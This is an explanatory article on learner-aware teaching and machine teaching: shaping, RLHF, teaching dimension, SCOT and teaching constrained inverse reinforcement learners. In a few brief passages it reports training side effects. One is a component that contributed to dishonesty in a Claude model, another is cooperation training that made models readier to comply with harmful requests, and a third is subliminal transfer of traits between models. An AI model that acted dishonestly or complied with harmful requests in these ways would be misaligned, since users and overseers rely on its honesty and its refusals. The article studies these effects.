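# Learner-aware teaching: should people tailor their feedback to the AI that learns from it?

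## Reporting a value and teaching a learner

Learner-aware teaching means choosing training signals for their effect on the particular system that learns from them. The more usual approach in machine learning is to give signals that record what the trainer thinks is good or correct. The alignment researcher Alex Turner illustrates the difference with dog training. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs gives it a treat when its front paws come slightly off the floor. The trainer doesn't care about slightly raised paws, and would say so if asked, but gives the treat because it helps build the standing behaviour that the trainer does want.

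Psychologists call this shaping. B. F. Skinner did it with pigeons, giving a bird food first for turning slightly towards a spot, then only for moving towards it, then only for getting closer still. The steps are there for a reason: an untrained pigeon may never produce the final behaviour by itself, so a trainer who held out for it would have nothing to reward. It follows that the same slight turn earns food early on and nothing later, although its worth to the trainer has not changed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, counts the evaluative feedback that people give to learning machines as shaping in this original sense. (Turner's wider claim, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that reward in general carves habits of thought into a system and does not state how good outcomes are.)

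### Teachers, learners and signals

From here on, the teacher is whoever supplies the signals: a person, a group of raters, or a model standing in for them. The learner is the system that those signals change. Training usually produces a policy, a rule for choosing what to do. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a map that gives a probability to every available action in every state of the environment. For a language model, the state is roughly the text so far, and the action is what the model writes next. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy is better the more reward it collects over time.

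Different kinds of feedback carry different information. A label gives the right answer for one input, and a demonstration shows the behaviour. A comparison states which of two outputs is better, and a scalar reward assigns a single number to an output or an action. A comparison is simple, but it may not show how strongly the rater prefers the winner, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adds that different kinds of feedback rule out different sets of possible reward functions, and that the best kind depends on how much feedback the teacher can give.

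In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner watches the teacher's demonstrations, infers a reward function that would explain them, and works out its own policy from that function.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making language models helpful and safe, usually starts from people's comparisons of outputs. Nobody can write down exactly what people want from a model's answers, so preference data serve as what Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls "the proxy signal we use to tune our models". Razin, Wang and colleagues describe the two steps in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, so that it gives higher scores to the outputs people prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far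 from where it began. People therefore teach the reward model directly, and the language model only through it. Some newer methods train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model; the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives direct preference optimization (DPO) as the best-known one.

Any finite set of signals fits many rules, which disagree about cases the signals don't cover. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these rules over others that fit the same data equally well. It can come from the network's design, the training algorithm, or even something as incidental as the random starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work on fine-tuning (further training) of the language model BERT, in which the results varied substantially with the starting weights and the order of the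 data.

### Two ideals for a signal

A value report is a signal meant to state how good the teacher thinks something is, regardless of who will learn from it. If v(x) is the teacher's actual opinion of an item x, and r(x) is what the teacher reports, then a good report is an accurate one: r(x) is close to v(x), or at least puts the items in the right order. Developers mostly grade reward models by accuracy too. According to Razin and colleagues, the usual benchmarks measure the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks correctly.

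A teaching signal has another test, which is the learner it produces. In symbols, the teacher should

choose D to maximise V(L(D)).

D is all the signals the teacher gives, whether labels, demonstrations, comparisons or rewards. L is the learning procedure, meaning everything that turns signals into a trained system, including the learner's starting state and inductive bias. L(D) is the resulting trained system. Unlike v, which scores single items, V scores the whole trained system. It is the system's true value by the teacher's standards, or how well it behaves once people use it.

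Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give a general version of this problem that adds a penalty for the signals, so a small D beats a large one that teaches equally well. They note that the teacher has to know the learning algorithm to write the problem down. In Tschiatschek and colleagues' version for demonstrations, the teacher picks demonstrations to maximise the reward that the learner's own policy will earn, which may differ from the reward of the demonstrated policy. A learner-agnostic teacher instead demonstrates the best policy, regardless of how the learner learns.

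The two ideals can conflict even in a very small problem. Zhu and colleagues consider a teacher who knows the slope of a straight line through the origin and may give the learner one labelled point. Say the true slope is 2, so the correct label at x = 1 is y = 2. A learner that uses ordinary least squares draws its line through this point and gets the correct slope of 2. A learner that uses ridge regression, which penalizes large slopes by an amount set by a weight λ, instead estimates the slope as xy/(x² + λ). With λ = 1, the correct label leads it to a slope of 1, half the true value.

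The teacher can correct this by giving the label 4 instead, so that the ridge learner computes a slope of 4/2 = 2. The label is false as a statement about the line, but it is the only label at x = 1 that teaches this learner the correct slope. The same label would teach the least-squares learner a slope of 4.

For the least-squares learner, the accurate label was also the best teaching signal. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is likewise always optimal when a developer uses scores only to pick the best of several finished outputs and trains nothing on them. How far the two ideals diverge depends on L.

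### Four ways to tailor a signal

Teachers can adapt their signals to a learner in at least four ways, which differ a good deal in how much they compromise the teacher's honesty. The names below are shorthand, not established terms.

Selecting means choosing which true signals to give. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a geologist wants students to tell igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rocks apart. She can't give them her own dividing lines directly, so she picks samples that show where the lines run. Every sample is a real rock with its correct name, so an objection to false labels doesn't apply. Selecting can also bring the ridge learner close to the right slope, which is 2. If the teacher chooses the point x = 10 and gives its correct label, 20, the learner's estimate is 200/101, or about 1.98.

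Rescaling keeps the order of the signals but changes their size or spacing. For example, a judge at a baking contest might privately score all the cakes between 7.0 and 7.4 but announce marks from 4 to 9 so that the bakers can see what made a difference. A measure of accuracy based only on rankings would show no change, though the bakers may well learn more.

Substituting means giving a signal that differs from what the teacher values because it trains the learner better. The dog's treat and the label of 4 are both examples. A darts coach also substitutes by telling a pupil whose throws always land left of the target to aim right of it. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an "honest" teacher, who has to use correct labels, from a "lying" one, who may attach any label to anything, and they remark that lying teachers may raise ethical questions in education. Whether substituting amounts to lying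 seems to depend on what people take the signal to mean. Someone who gives a dog a treat asserts nothing, but someone who enters a 9 on a form under "how good is this answer?" is asserting something, and other people may rely on it.

Reframing changes the instruction or context around the trained behaviour but not the behaviour itself. A parent teaching a child a card game might say that bluffing is part of this game, hoping the child will learn to bluff at cards but not elsewhere. Researchers do something similar with language models, called inoculation prompting. Where training examples show a bad behaviour, they rewrite the prompts to request it explicitly. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduces the spread of bad behaviour beyond the training examples. The technique's inventors explain that requested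 behaviour is less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change.

### The argument for tailoring, and its weak point

The case for learner-aware teaching rests on three premises:

1. The goal of giving the signals is a well-behaved learner.
2. The same signal affects different learners differently.
3. The teacher can predict the effect on this learner well enough to improve on a plain value report.

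The first is easy to accept when the signals are used only for training, but it fails when people also want them as a record, for instance to evaluate a finished system.

The second claim has good support. The ridge example proves that it can hold, and real neural networks provide further cases. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with several public reward models and found that the most effective reward model varied from one language model to the next. A stranger case is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated data. Researchers instruct one model to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and train a second model on those numbers. The second model can come to favour cats, but the same numbers can fail to teach that preference to another model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains that the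 trait transfers most consistently when both models derive from the same original, though it can also transfer between different models if the material is broad enough.

The third premise is the most doubtful. The AI company Anthropic included a component on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents in the training of its model Claude Opus 4.7. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic found the component had contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of the next version. Few teachers know their learner better than the company that built it, yet Anthropic's training still had an effect that the company didn't want.

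Controlled tests support the same conclusion. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) had machine learning researchers read training datasets and predict a behaviour that each would induce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model on the same datasets. People may do better on ordinary data, since the project was about surprising side effects. Still, the gap between the researchers and the model suggests that teachers who want to tailor their feedback should probably not rely on unaided intuition.

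Even strong models are sometimes poor at predicting how training will change a model. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned language models towards one of 24 traits at a time and measured the effect on the others. Training on examples of cooperation, for instance, also made models readier to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, tried to forecast such side effects from a description of the experiment, but its forecasts correlated with the results at only about 0.35, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values predicted almost nothing (a correlation of 0.05), while methods that use the model's internal activity did better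 (0.45).

All of these figures concern side effects, so they count less against the premise than they seem to. The intended effect is much more dependable. In the experiments of Hunter and colleagues, some of which used training and some only prompts, 216 of 240 attempts moved the target trait in the right direction by at least a set minimum, and the side effects were on average about a quarter as large as the intended change. Trying things out also works better than forecasting. The side effects of fine-tuning one model correlated at 0.71 with the side effects of the same fine-tuning on other models. A teacher can therefore learn about one learner by experimenting on another, which supports the third premise, but these learners were also fairly alike, which somewhat weakens the second.

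How much a teacher needs to predict about the learner depends on the form of tailoring. A geologist who misjudges her students has still shown them correctly named rocks, but a teacher who gives the label 4 to the wrong learner has taught it something false, which can be harmful.

Plain value reports, however, have the advantage that other people can use them. Liu and colleagues took six existing preference datasets, sorted the pairs by the value they illustrate, and trained four different base models on them. One of the datasets dates from 2022, before those models existed, so its raters could not have tailored their feedback to them. The learner also keeps changing within a single project. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that RLHF in production is an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Feedback tailored to last month's model may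 not suit the present one, just as a treat for slightly raised paws is no use to a dog that can already stand.

Value reports from many people can also be pooled, since they all answer the same question. A second rater can check a report by reading the same answer and judging whether 7 out of 10 was fair. To judge whether the label 4 was a good one, the rater would also need to know which learner it was for and what λ was.

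## Choosing the fewest examples that teach a given learner

The geologist has to find rock samples that will teach her students the dividing lines she already knows. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, treats this as the inverse of machine learning. A machine teacher starts with the model she wants and the learning algorithm, and looks for an optimal training set, usually the smallest one that works.

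Zhu and colleagues compare choosing a training set to sending a coded message. The target model is the message, the training set is the coded text, and the learning algorithm is the decoder. Many training sets may decode to the same model, so the teacher can send the smallest one.

### Two labels instead of a thousand

Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above some threshold are positive and the rest are negative, and the learner has to find the threshold to within ε. Zhu and colleagues use this problem to compare three ways of getting labels.

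With n random labelled numbers, the gaps between neighbours average about 1/n. The learner can only narrow the threshold to the gap between the highest negative number and the lowest positive one, so it needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε. For an error of 0.001, that is about 1,000 labels.

A learner that can choose which numbers to ask about needs far fewer labels if it uses binary search. It asks about the middle of the interval where the threshold could still be, and each answer eliminates half of the interval. The number of labels grows only with log(1/ε), so about 10 are enough for an error of 0.001.

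A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two labels, no matter how small ε is. If the threshold is 0.6, she can label 0.5995 negative and 0.6005 positive, so the learner must place its threshold between those two points.

This close pair works for any consistent learner, meaning one that always chooses a rule that fits all its labels. Other pairs work only for some learners. Suppose the teacher labels 0.5 negative and 0.7 positive. A learner that takes the midpoint arrives at exactly 0.6, while one that takes the lowest threshold consistent with the labels arrives just above 0.5. Both thresholds fit the data, and the learners differ only in their inductive bias.

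The lowest-threshold learner is easy to teach if the teacher knows what it is. One negative label at 0.5999 brings it to within 0.0001 of the target, and it needs no positive label. But if she has to choose from a pool of real items, and the ones nearest to 0.6 are 0.5 and 0.7, she can teach the midpoint learner the exact target, while the lowest-threshold learner will be off by about 0.1.

The midpoint learner is a simple case of a support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Zhu and colleagues point out that two examples can teach such a learner any flat boundary, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. The teacher can place them so that the boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle. A learner that didn't maximize its distance from the examples could draw countless other boundaries between the same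 two points.

### Teaching every consistent learner

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, which appeared as a journal article in 1995, ask for examples that work on every consistent learner. Their teacher knows which rules the learner might adopt (the class C) but not the algorithm by which it chooses among them. A teaching sequence for a rule c is a list of labelled examples that only c, out of all the rules in C, fits. The teaching dimension of C is the number of examples needed for its hardest rule:

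TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

If thresholds and items come only in hundredths, the teaching dimension is 2. A negative label at 0.59 and a positive one at 0.60 leave 0.60 as the only possible threshold. If thresholds and items can be any real numbers, no finite set of labels is enough, because other thresholds always fit between the highest negative label and the lowest positive one. The midpoint learner still reached exactly 0.6 with two labels, so knowing a learner's bias can make exact teaching possible where it otherwise isn't.

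Requiring the examples to work for every consistent learner also prevents cheating. Otherwise, a teacher and learner could agree beforehand that showing item 7 means "the answer is rule 7", and they would need only one example for any rule.

For some classes, a few examples are enough even under this strict requirement. Goldman and Kearns show that teaching a rectangle on a grid takes at most six examples, however large the rectangle is: two positive ones at opposite corners and a negative one just outside each side. A box in d dimensions takes 2 + 2d examples.

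Other classes look simple but are as hard to teach as a class can be. A version of their example uses a basket of 100 mushrooms, where the possible rules are that all the mushrooms are edible or that all but one are. Teaching "all but number 7" takes one example, mushroom 7 labeled "poisonous". Teaching "all edible" takes the whole basket of 100, since each mushroom labeled "edible" rules out only one of the 100 rival rules.

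A teacher who knows something about the learner can need fewer examples. A learner that assumes everything is edible until it sees a counterexample needs no examples to learn "all edible", and only one to learn any of the other rules. More generally, if the learner ranks the rules in a fixed order of preference, the teacher has to eliminate only the wrong rules that the learner ranks at least as high as the target (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018, *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*).

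Teaching dimension demands perfect learning and counts nothing but examples. The general version of the problem from Zhu and colleagues, with its penalty for signals, loosens both conditions. The teacher minimises

TeachingRisk(L(D)) + η × TeachingCost(D).

The risk is how dissatisfied the teacher is with the trained system L(D). The cost may be the number of examples or, for instance, the effort a student needs to take them in. η sets how much risk the teacher will accept to lower the cost. She can also cap either the risk or the cost and minimise the other. Teaching dimension is the special case in which the cost is the number of examples and the risk is infinite unless the target is the only rule consistent with them.

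Finding the smallest set can take a great deal of computation. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them. Goldman and Kearns show that this is equivalent to the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. A greedy teacher, who always adds the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules, gets within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. But the minimum itself can be enormous. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that even some fairly short logical formulas built only from "and" and "or" take exponentially many examples to teach.

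### Demonstrations that pin down a reward

The same covering idea applies to demonstrations. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) look for the fewest demonstrations an IRL learner needs to behave as well as its teacher. They assume that the reward of a state s is a weighted sum of its features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w their weights. The learner knows the features and has to infer the weights.

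The learner can't infer the teacher's reward weights exactly, because infinitely many reward functions explain any given behaviour. Doubling all the weights, for instance, never changes which action is best. But the teacher succeeds as long as the learner ends up with any weights that make the teacher's policy optimal, except the useless ones that give every state the same reward.

Each demonstrated choice narrows down the weights. Suppose the teacher takes action a in state s, when she could have taken b. Let μ(s,a) be the total amount of each feature she can expect to encounter if she takes a and acts optimally afterwards, with later amounts counting for less. If her choice was optimal, a was at least as good as b, so

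w · (μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

This inequality splits the space of possible weights along a plane through the origin, and the learner can discard all the weights on one side.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows of three cells. The exit is at the top left, the cell beside it is grey, and the rest are white. The teacher prefers to avoid grey. If she starts at the top right, the direct route crosses the grey cell, and the detour along the bottom replaces it with three white ones. With a discount of 0.9 per step, taking the detour shows that the penalty for a grey cell is at least 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. If she starts directly below the grey cell, both routes are equally long, and avoiding grey shows only that it is no better than white. Both demonstrations are truthful and optimal, but only the one from the top right teaches the whole policy.

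Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), finds such demonstrations in five steps:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true reward, and the expected feature totals μ for each state and action.
2. Write down all the inequalities that this policy implies.
3. Remove the redundant ones, which already follow from the others.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations from every possible starting state, and note which of the remaining inequalities each would reveal.
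5. Pick the candidate that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until all are covered.

Brown and Niekum prove that the algorithm always finishes, and they state that it comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best solution. That factor is normally the guarantee for a slightly different problem, covering as much as possible with a fixed number of sets. The usual guarantee for a greedy method that tries to cover everything with as few sets as possible is weaker and logarithmic. Either guarantee requires a learner that treats the demonstrations as free of errors and respects every inequality, and they show that three common types of IRL do this.

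### How much the choice of demonstrations matters

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) had already taken a different approach. Its method estimates the volume of weights still possible by sampling random weight vectors from a cube and counting how many satisfy the inequalities revealed so far. It then adds the demonstration that shrinks this volume most.

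They tested the method on four navigation tasks with three features each. To do equally well, learners given randomly chosen demonstrations of the same optimal behaviour needed about 16 times as many as the method used on the two tasks with a single destination, and about 8 times as many on the two with a choice of destinations. In one task, a robot could take a short route over ground with a high penalty or a long one over ground with a low penalty, and the method needed only one demonstration. That demonstration started where the short route was almost worth taking, so choosing the long one revealed a lot about how heavily the ground was penalised.

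People rarely find the best demonstrations without help. In Cakmak and Lopes's experiment, 5 of 40 participants found them on their own, compared with 17 of another 40 who got a short hint to start where the alternatives are also good. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) also derives guidance for human teachers from machine teaching.

Measuring progress by volume has a flaw, however. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state, the two inequalities together confine the weights to a flat slice. A slice has no volume, so the method stops, even though the slice may still contain many different reward functions. Volumes are also hard to estimate when there are many features. Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, with each demonstration consisting of a single action in a single state:

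| Method | Demonstrated actions | Wrong actions after learning | Reward lost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the volume (10 million samples) | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 s |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | under 0.001 s |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12.4 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1.0 s |

The volume method used the fewest demonstrations because it stopped too early. Comparing SCOT with random choice is the better test of whether selection is worthwhile, since the random demonstrations were just as correct as SCOT's and about as numerous. SCOT's selection cut the share of wrong actions from 10% to under 1%. The reward at stake was small, though, so most of the mistakes after random demonstrations must have been minor.

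A learner can also get much of the benefit of a teacher by choosing well which demonstrations to request. In another experiment, on 100 random grids, Brown and Niekum let the learner choose the state each demonstration started from. The best of three published strategies, which picks the state where the learner's policy risks losing the most, came close to SCOT's performance.

SCOT can't replace a human teacher, because it needs the true reward function as an input, and someone who could write that function down could give it directly to the learner. Zhu and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that a person may know exactly what behaviour she wants without being able to express it as a model, and can still pick informative examples. That seems right, but she would be following the algorithm's principle without its guarantee.

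### When it helps to watch the learner

SCOT chooses all its demonstrations before the learner sees any. Chen and colleagues prove that checking the learner's progress before choosing the next example, as a human tutor normally would, sometimes doesn't help. They compare a teacher who sees the learner's current rule before giving each example with one who knows only the learner's starting rule. Both teachers know how the learner chooses among the rules that fit the examples.

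If the learner's preferences don't depend on the rule it currently holds, the two teachers need the same number of examples in the worst case. The teacher has to eliminate the same wrong rules whichever rule the learner holds, so finding out which rule it holds doesn't reduce the number to eliminate.

Watching the learner can help only if its next rule depends on its current one and some of the rules it might move to are tied. Without ties, a teacher who knows the learner well enough can predict every move.

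Chen and colleagues give an example in which watching the learner helps a lot. A learner guesses that the positive cells on a grid form two separate rectangles, when there is only one. When a negative label turns up inside the unwanted rectangle, the learner moves as few edges as it can, and there may be several equally small ways to do so. A teacher who sees which change it made can aim the next label at what is left of the rectangle, while a teacher who can't see has to prepare for every possibility. If the learner's original guess covers N cells, the teacher who can't see needs more examples than the one who can, by a factor that grows at least as fast as N/log N.

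The same paper describes a test with 200 people on an 8 × 8 grid. The adaptive teaching program needed fewer examples than a greedy one that eliminated as many rules as possible, but the difference was large only when people started with two rectangles and the target was a single rectangle. The test doesn't show how much watching the learner helped by itself, because the greedy program also lacked a model of how people revise their guesses.

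*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea of watching the learner to IRL. The learner adjusts its estimate of the reward a little after each demonstration, and the teacher picks the next demonstration to move that estimate as close as possible to the target. In a simulated driving environment, learners progressed much faster this way than with random demonstrations. A second teacher, which didn't know how the learner updated and had only a noisy estimate of its policy, did nearly as well.

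This learner's updates follow a fixed formula, so a teacher who knew everything about it could have computed the whole sequence of demonstrations in advance. Watching the learner is more useful to a teacher who knows less about it, because her observations partly fill the gaps in her knowledge.

### True examples and a known learner

All the labels and demonstrations here are true, so the teacher tailors her teaching only by choosing which ones to show. She has no reason to give a consistent learner false labels, because a single one would make it permanently discard the correct rule. A demonstration of an inferior action would also make an IRL learner that respects every inequality rule out the true reward. The ridge learner could benefit from a false label only because it doesn't try to fit its data exactly.

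True examples can still mislead a learner about things other than the one being taught. Zhu and colleagues note that most learners treat their data as a random sample. A learner that treated the labels at 0.5995 and 0.6005 this way would get the threshold right, but it might infer that all numbers lie close to 0.6.

The results also depend on what the teacher knows about the learner. For the close pair of labels, she needs to know only that the learner is consistent. For the wide pair, she needs to know its exact bias. For SCOT, she must know which features the learner uses and how it interprets demonstrations. The learner must also be able and willing to act on the reward it infers. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (Cao and Tsang, 2021) reports that the usual optimisation generally fails if the learner reveals nothing about its parameters, and *Know Thy Student* (Wang, Wu and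 Goodman, 2022) reports that a teacher who guesses those parameters can teach arbitrarily badly.

A teacher who is unsure about the learner can use examples that would work for any consistent learner. This takes almost no extra work with thresholds, since the close pair and the wide pair both have two examples, but with the mushrooms she would have to label all 100 for a learner that may not have needed any labels.

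## Demonstrating to a learner that cannot or will not copy the best behaviour

An optimal teaching set for IRL shows the learner what to value, but some learners can't act on it and others have preferences of their own. Tschiatschek and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that prefers highways for safety, while its teacher demonstrates the most fuel-efficient route. They also imagine a robot showing a vegetarian how to roast a chicken. In such cases, the behaviour the teacher considers best may be the wrong one to demonstrate.

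### Describing behaviour by its totals

Tschiatschek and colleagues describe a whole policy by its feature expectations, which are expected feature totals like those SCOT computes for single actions. If the features are stars and pluses, a policy that collects 3 stars and 2 pluses on average has feature expectations (3, 2). The reward is again a weighted sum of the features, so these totals are enough to calculate a policy's expected total reward. If each star is worth 1.0 and each plus 0.9, the expected total reward for (3, 2) is 4.8.

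A standard IRL learner looks for a policy whose totals match those of the demonstrations. This learner is easy to teach because the teacher only has to demonstrate the best policy often enough.

A learner with constraints has a smaller set of feasible policies, the ones it can and will carry out. If the demonstrated totals are feasible, it matches them. Otherwise it adopts the feasible policy with the closest totals, which is geometrically a projection onto the feasible set. The learner measures closeness without regard to reward because it doesn't know what the teacher values.

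### What it is worth to know the constraints

Suppose an agent can collect at most 10 objects, and the learner will take at most one star. The best policy is to collect 10 stars and no pluses, or (10, 0), and a learner-agnostic teacher demonstrates this. The closest the learner can get is (1, 0), because each plus would take it further from the demonstration, which has none. It therefore earns a reward of only 1, even though it was willing to collect pluses too.

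A learner-aware teacher demonstrates (1, 9) instead. The learner copies this exactly and earns 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1.

The first theorem of Tschiatschek and colleagues states the general rule, for a teacher who can convey the totals exactly:

value of awareness = (reward of the best feasible policy) − (reward of the feasible policy closest to the overall best one) ≥ 0.

In the example, the difference is 9.1 − 1 = 8.1. It is never negative, because the policy in the second term is feasible and so can't do better than the best feasible one. It is zero if the learner can copy the overall best policy, or if the closest feasible policy is also the best feasible one.

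The demonstration of (1, 9) is a case of substituting. The teacher would rather have 10 stars, but anyone who took her demonstration as optimal would conclude that stars and pluses are worth the same. A learner without the constraint would copy it and earn 9.1 instead of 10. That loss of 0.9 is small next to the 8.1 that a learner with the constraint could gain, so the teacher should demonstrate (1, 9) if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the learner has the constraint.

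### Five learners in a grid

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested this on 10 × 10 grids with two stars, two pluses and two dots worth 0.2 each. Objects reappear as soon as the agent collects them, so the best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. Each collection has a 10% chance of ending the run. Some cells on or near the stars are green, and some near the pluses are yellow. Four of the five learners prefer to avoid some of these coloured cells.

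These preferences are soft, so the learner weighs a penalty for departing from the demonstrations against a penalty for going near the coloured cells. In the main experiment, the second penalty counts twice as much. The aware teacher must predict which policy the learner would adopt after each possible demonstration, then search for the demonstration with the best result. The search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so the researchers ran it from two starting points and kept the better result. The table gives the learners' average rewards over 10 random grids.

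| Learner | What it avoids | Agnostic teacher | Aware teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| L2 | Being on or next to a green cell | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| L3 | Also being two cells from green, or on yellow | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| L4 | Also being next to yellow | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| L5 | Also being two cells from yellow | 0.00 | 1.30 |

With the agnostic teacher, a single kind of preference reduces the reward from 8 to almost nothing. Its demonstrations contain only stars, so a learner that avoids stars has no reason to think anything else is worth collecting. The aware teacher's results also fall as preferences are added, presumably because the learner is willing to collect less and less.

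The teacher's awareness matters more when the learner gives its own preferences more weight. When copying counted ten times as much as the preferences, the learners earned about 8.4 with either teacher. When copying counted only twice as much, L2 did equally well with both teachers, but L3 still earned 0.01 with the agnostic teacher and 5.20 with the aware one.

One conference reviewer of the paper by Tschiatschek and colleagues complained that a teacher who ignores the learner's constraints should obviously do worse, which made the results sound trivial. That criticism is fair for the theorem, which follows almost directly from the definitions, but less fair for the measure of how much worse that teacher does. The reviewer also acknowledged that the paper deals with a teacher who doesn't know the constraints.

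### Discovering the constraints by teaching

A teacher who doesn't know the learner's constraints and gets no feedback generally can't do better than to ignore them. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore let her teach in rounds. She gives a demonstration, observes the totals of the policy the learner adopts, and uses them to choose the next demonstration. Their two algorithms for this both assume that the learner projects onto its feasible set, and that a learner willing to follow two policies is also willing to follow any mixture of them.

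In the first algorithm, AdAware-Vol, the teacher keeps a list of policies that may be feasible, starting with all of them. In the example, she demonstrates (10, 0) and sees the learner settle on (1, 0). She infers that it will never take more than one star, because otherwise it would have moved closer to the demonstration by mixing a little of a policy with more stars into (1, 0). She therefore crosses off every policy with more than one star. She then demonstrates the best remaining policy, (1, 9), and the learner copies it.

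With more complicated constraints, each round removes more policies from the list. The teacher never removes a feasible policy, so her demonstration is always at least as good as the best feasible policy. She stops when the learner's totals are within ε of the demonstrated ones, and the learner's reward is then at most ε below the best feasible reward. If the constraints are m linear inequalities and there are d reward features, this takes at most on the order of m^d rounds, a limit that grows very quickly with the number of features.

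In the second algorithm, AdAware-Lin, the teacher starts from what the learner does now and demonstrates more of everything valuable, in proportion to its worth. From (1, 0), she demonstrates about (5.7, 4.3), which is as far as the limit of 10 objects allows. The learner refuses the extra stars but accepts the pluses, which gives (1, 4.3) and a reward of 4.8. The reward rises to 6.9 and then 7.9 in the next two rounds, and keeps getting closer to 9.1.

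The guarantee for AdAware-Lin requires that whenever the learner is more than ε short of the best feasible reward, the teacher can find a demonstration at least a fixed step α ahead of the learner. The learner's reward then rises in every round and comes within 2ε of the best feasible reward after at most on the order of (D²/εα) × log(D/ε) rounds, where D is the largest distance between the totals of any two policies.

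Tschiatschek and colleagues also tested both algorithms on a version of L2 with a hard limit on how much it would go near green cells. On the 10 × 10 grids, a teacher who knew the limit scored 7.62. AdAware-Lin scored 6.14 after three rounds and 7.64 by the end. AdAware-Vol improved faster, reaching 7.50 after three rounds, but then fell to 6.85 because the simulated learner only approximated the projection, which misled the teacher about which policies were feasible. The agnostic teacher scored 3.94, much more than in the table above, because this version of L2 allowed some time near green cells.

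They also included a cautious teacher, who assumed that the learner had all the preferences of L5. This teacher got a reward of only 1.68, less than half as much as the teacher who ignored the constraints. The cautious teacher demonstrated only what L5 would accept, and L2 copied this, leaving behind valuable objects that it would have been willing to collect. Preparing for every possible learner requires only extra examples when the teacher gives labels, but it can reduce the reward when the teacher gives demonstrations, because a learner that matches what it sees has no reason to do better than the teacher.

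All these teachers observe the learner's exact totals in every round, which is a demanding assumption. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023), the teacher doesn't know how the learner updates and sees it drive along just one simulated road per round. The teacher picks the road where a wrong estimate of the learner could do the most harm, infers the learner's current policy from the drive, and then demonstrates something that a good driver would do but the learner probably wouldn't. This teacher took 46 rounds on average to bring the learner within 0.5 of the optimal reward, compared with 96 for random demonstrations and 27 for a teacher who knew the learner's policy exactly. A version that assumed the learner stayed the same across all the drives took 102, so observing a learner can be worse than not observing it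 if the teacher ignores how it changes.

### A learner that cannot see what matters

The L2 learner can see the stars, but the learner in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) can't observe some of the features the teacher cares about. The paper's example is a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the agent has to move left or right at every step. The best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, for an average of 0.75 per step.

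The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. It could copy the demonstration correctly, but it could also go left and alternate between the first two cells, for an average of −0.75. Both policies spend the same time in the middle, so they match the demonstration equally well. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner gets either 0.25 or −0.25. This improves the worst case but not the average, because a learner that picked a side at random would average zero after either demonstration.

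Haug and colleagues measure the problem with what they call the teaching risk. Let w be the true reward weights, scaled to length 1, and call a change in the features invisible if the learner can't detect it. Then

teaching risk = the maximum of w · v over all invisible changes v of length at most 1.

The risk is 0 if the learner can see everything the reward depends on and 1 if it can see none of it. In the example it is 1, because the only cell the learner recognises gives no reward. The risk would fall to 0.77 if the learner could also recognise the rightmost cell, and to 0.45 if it could also recognise both end cells.

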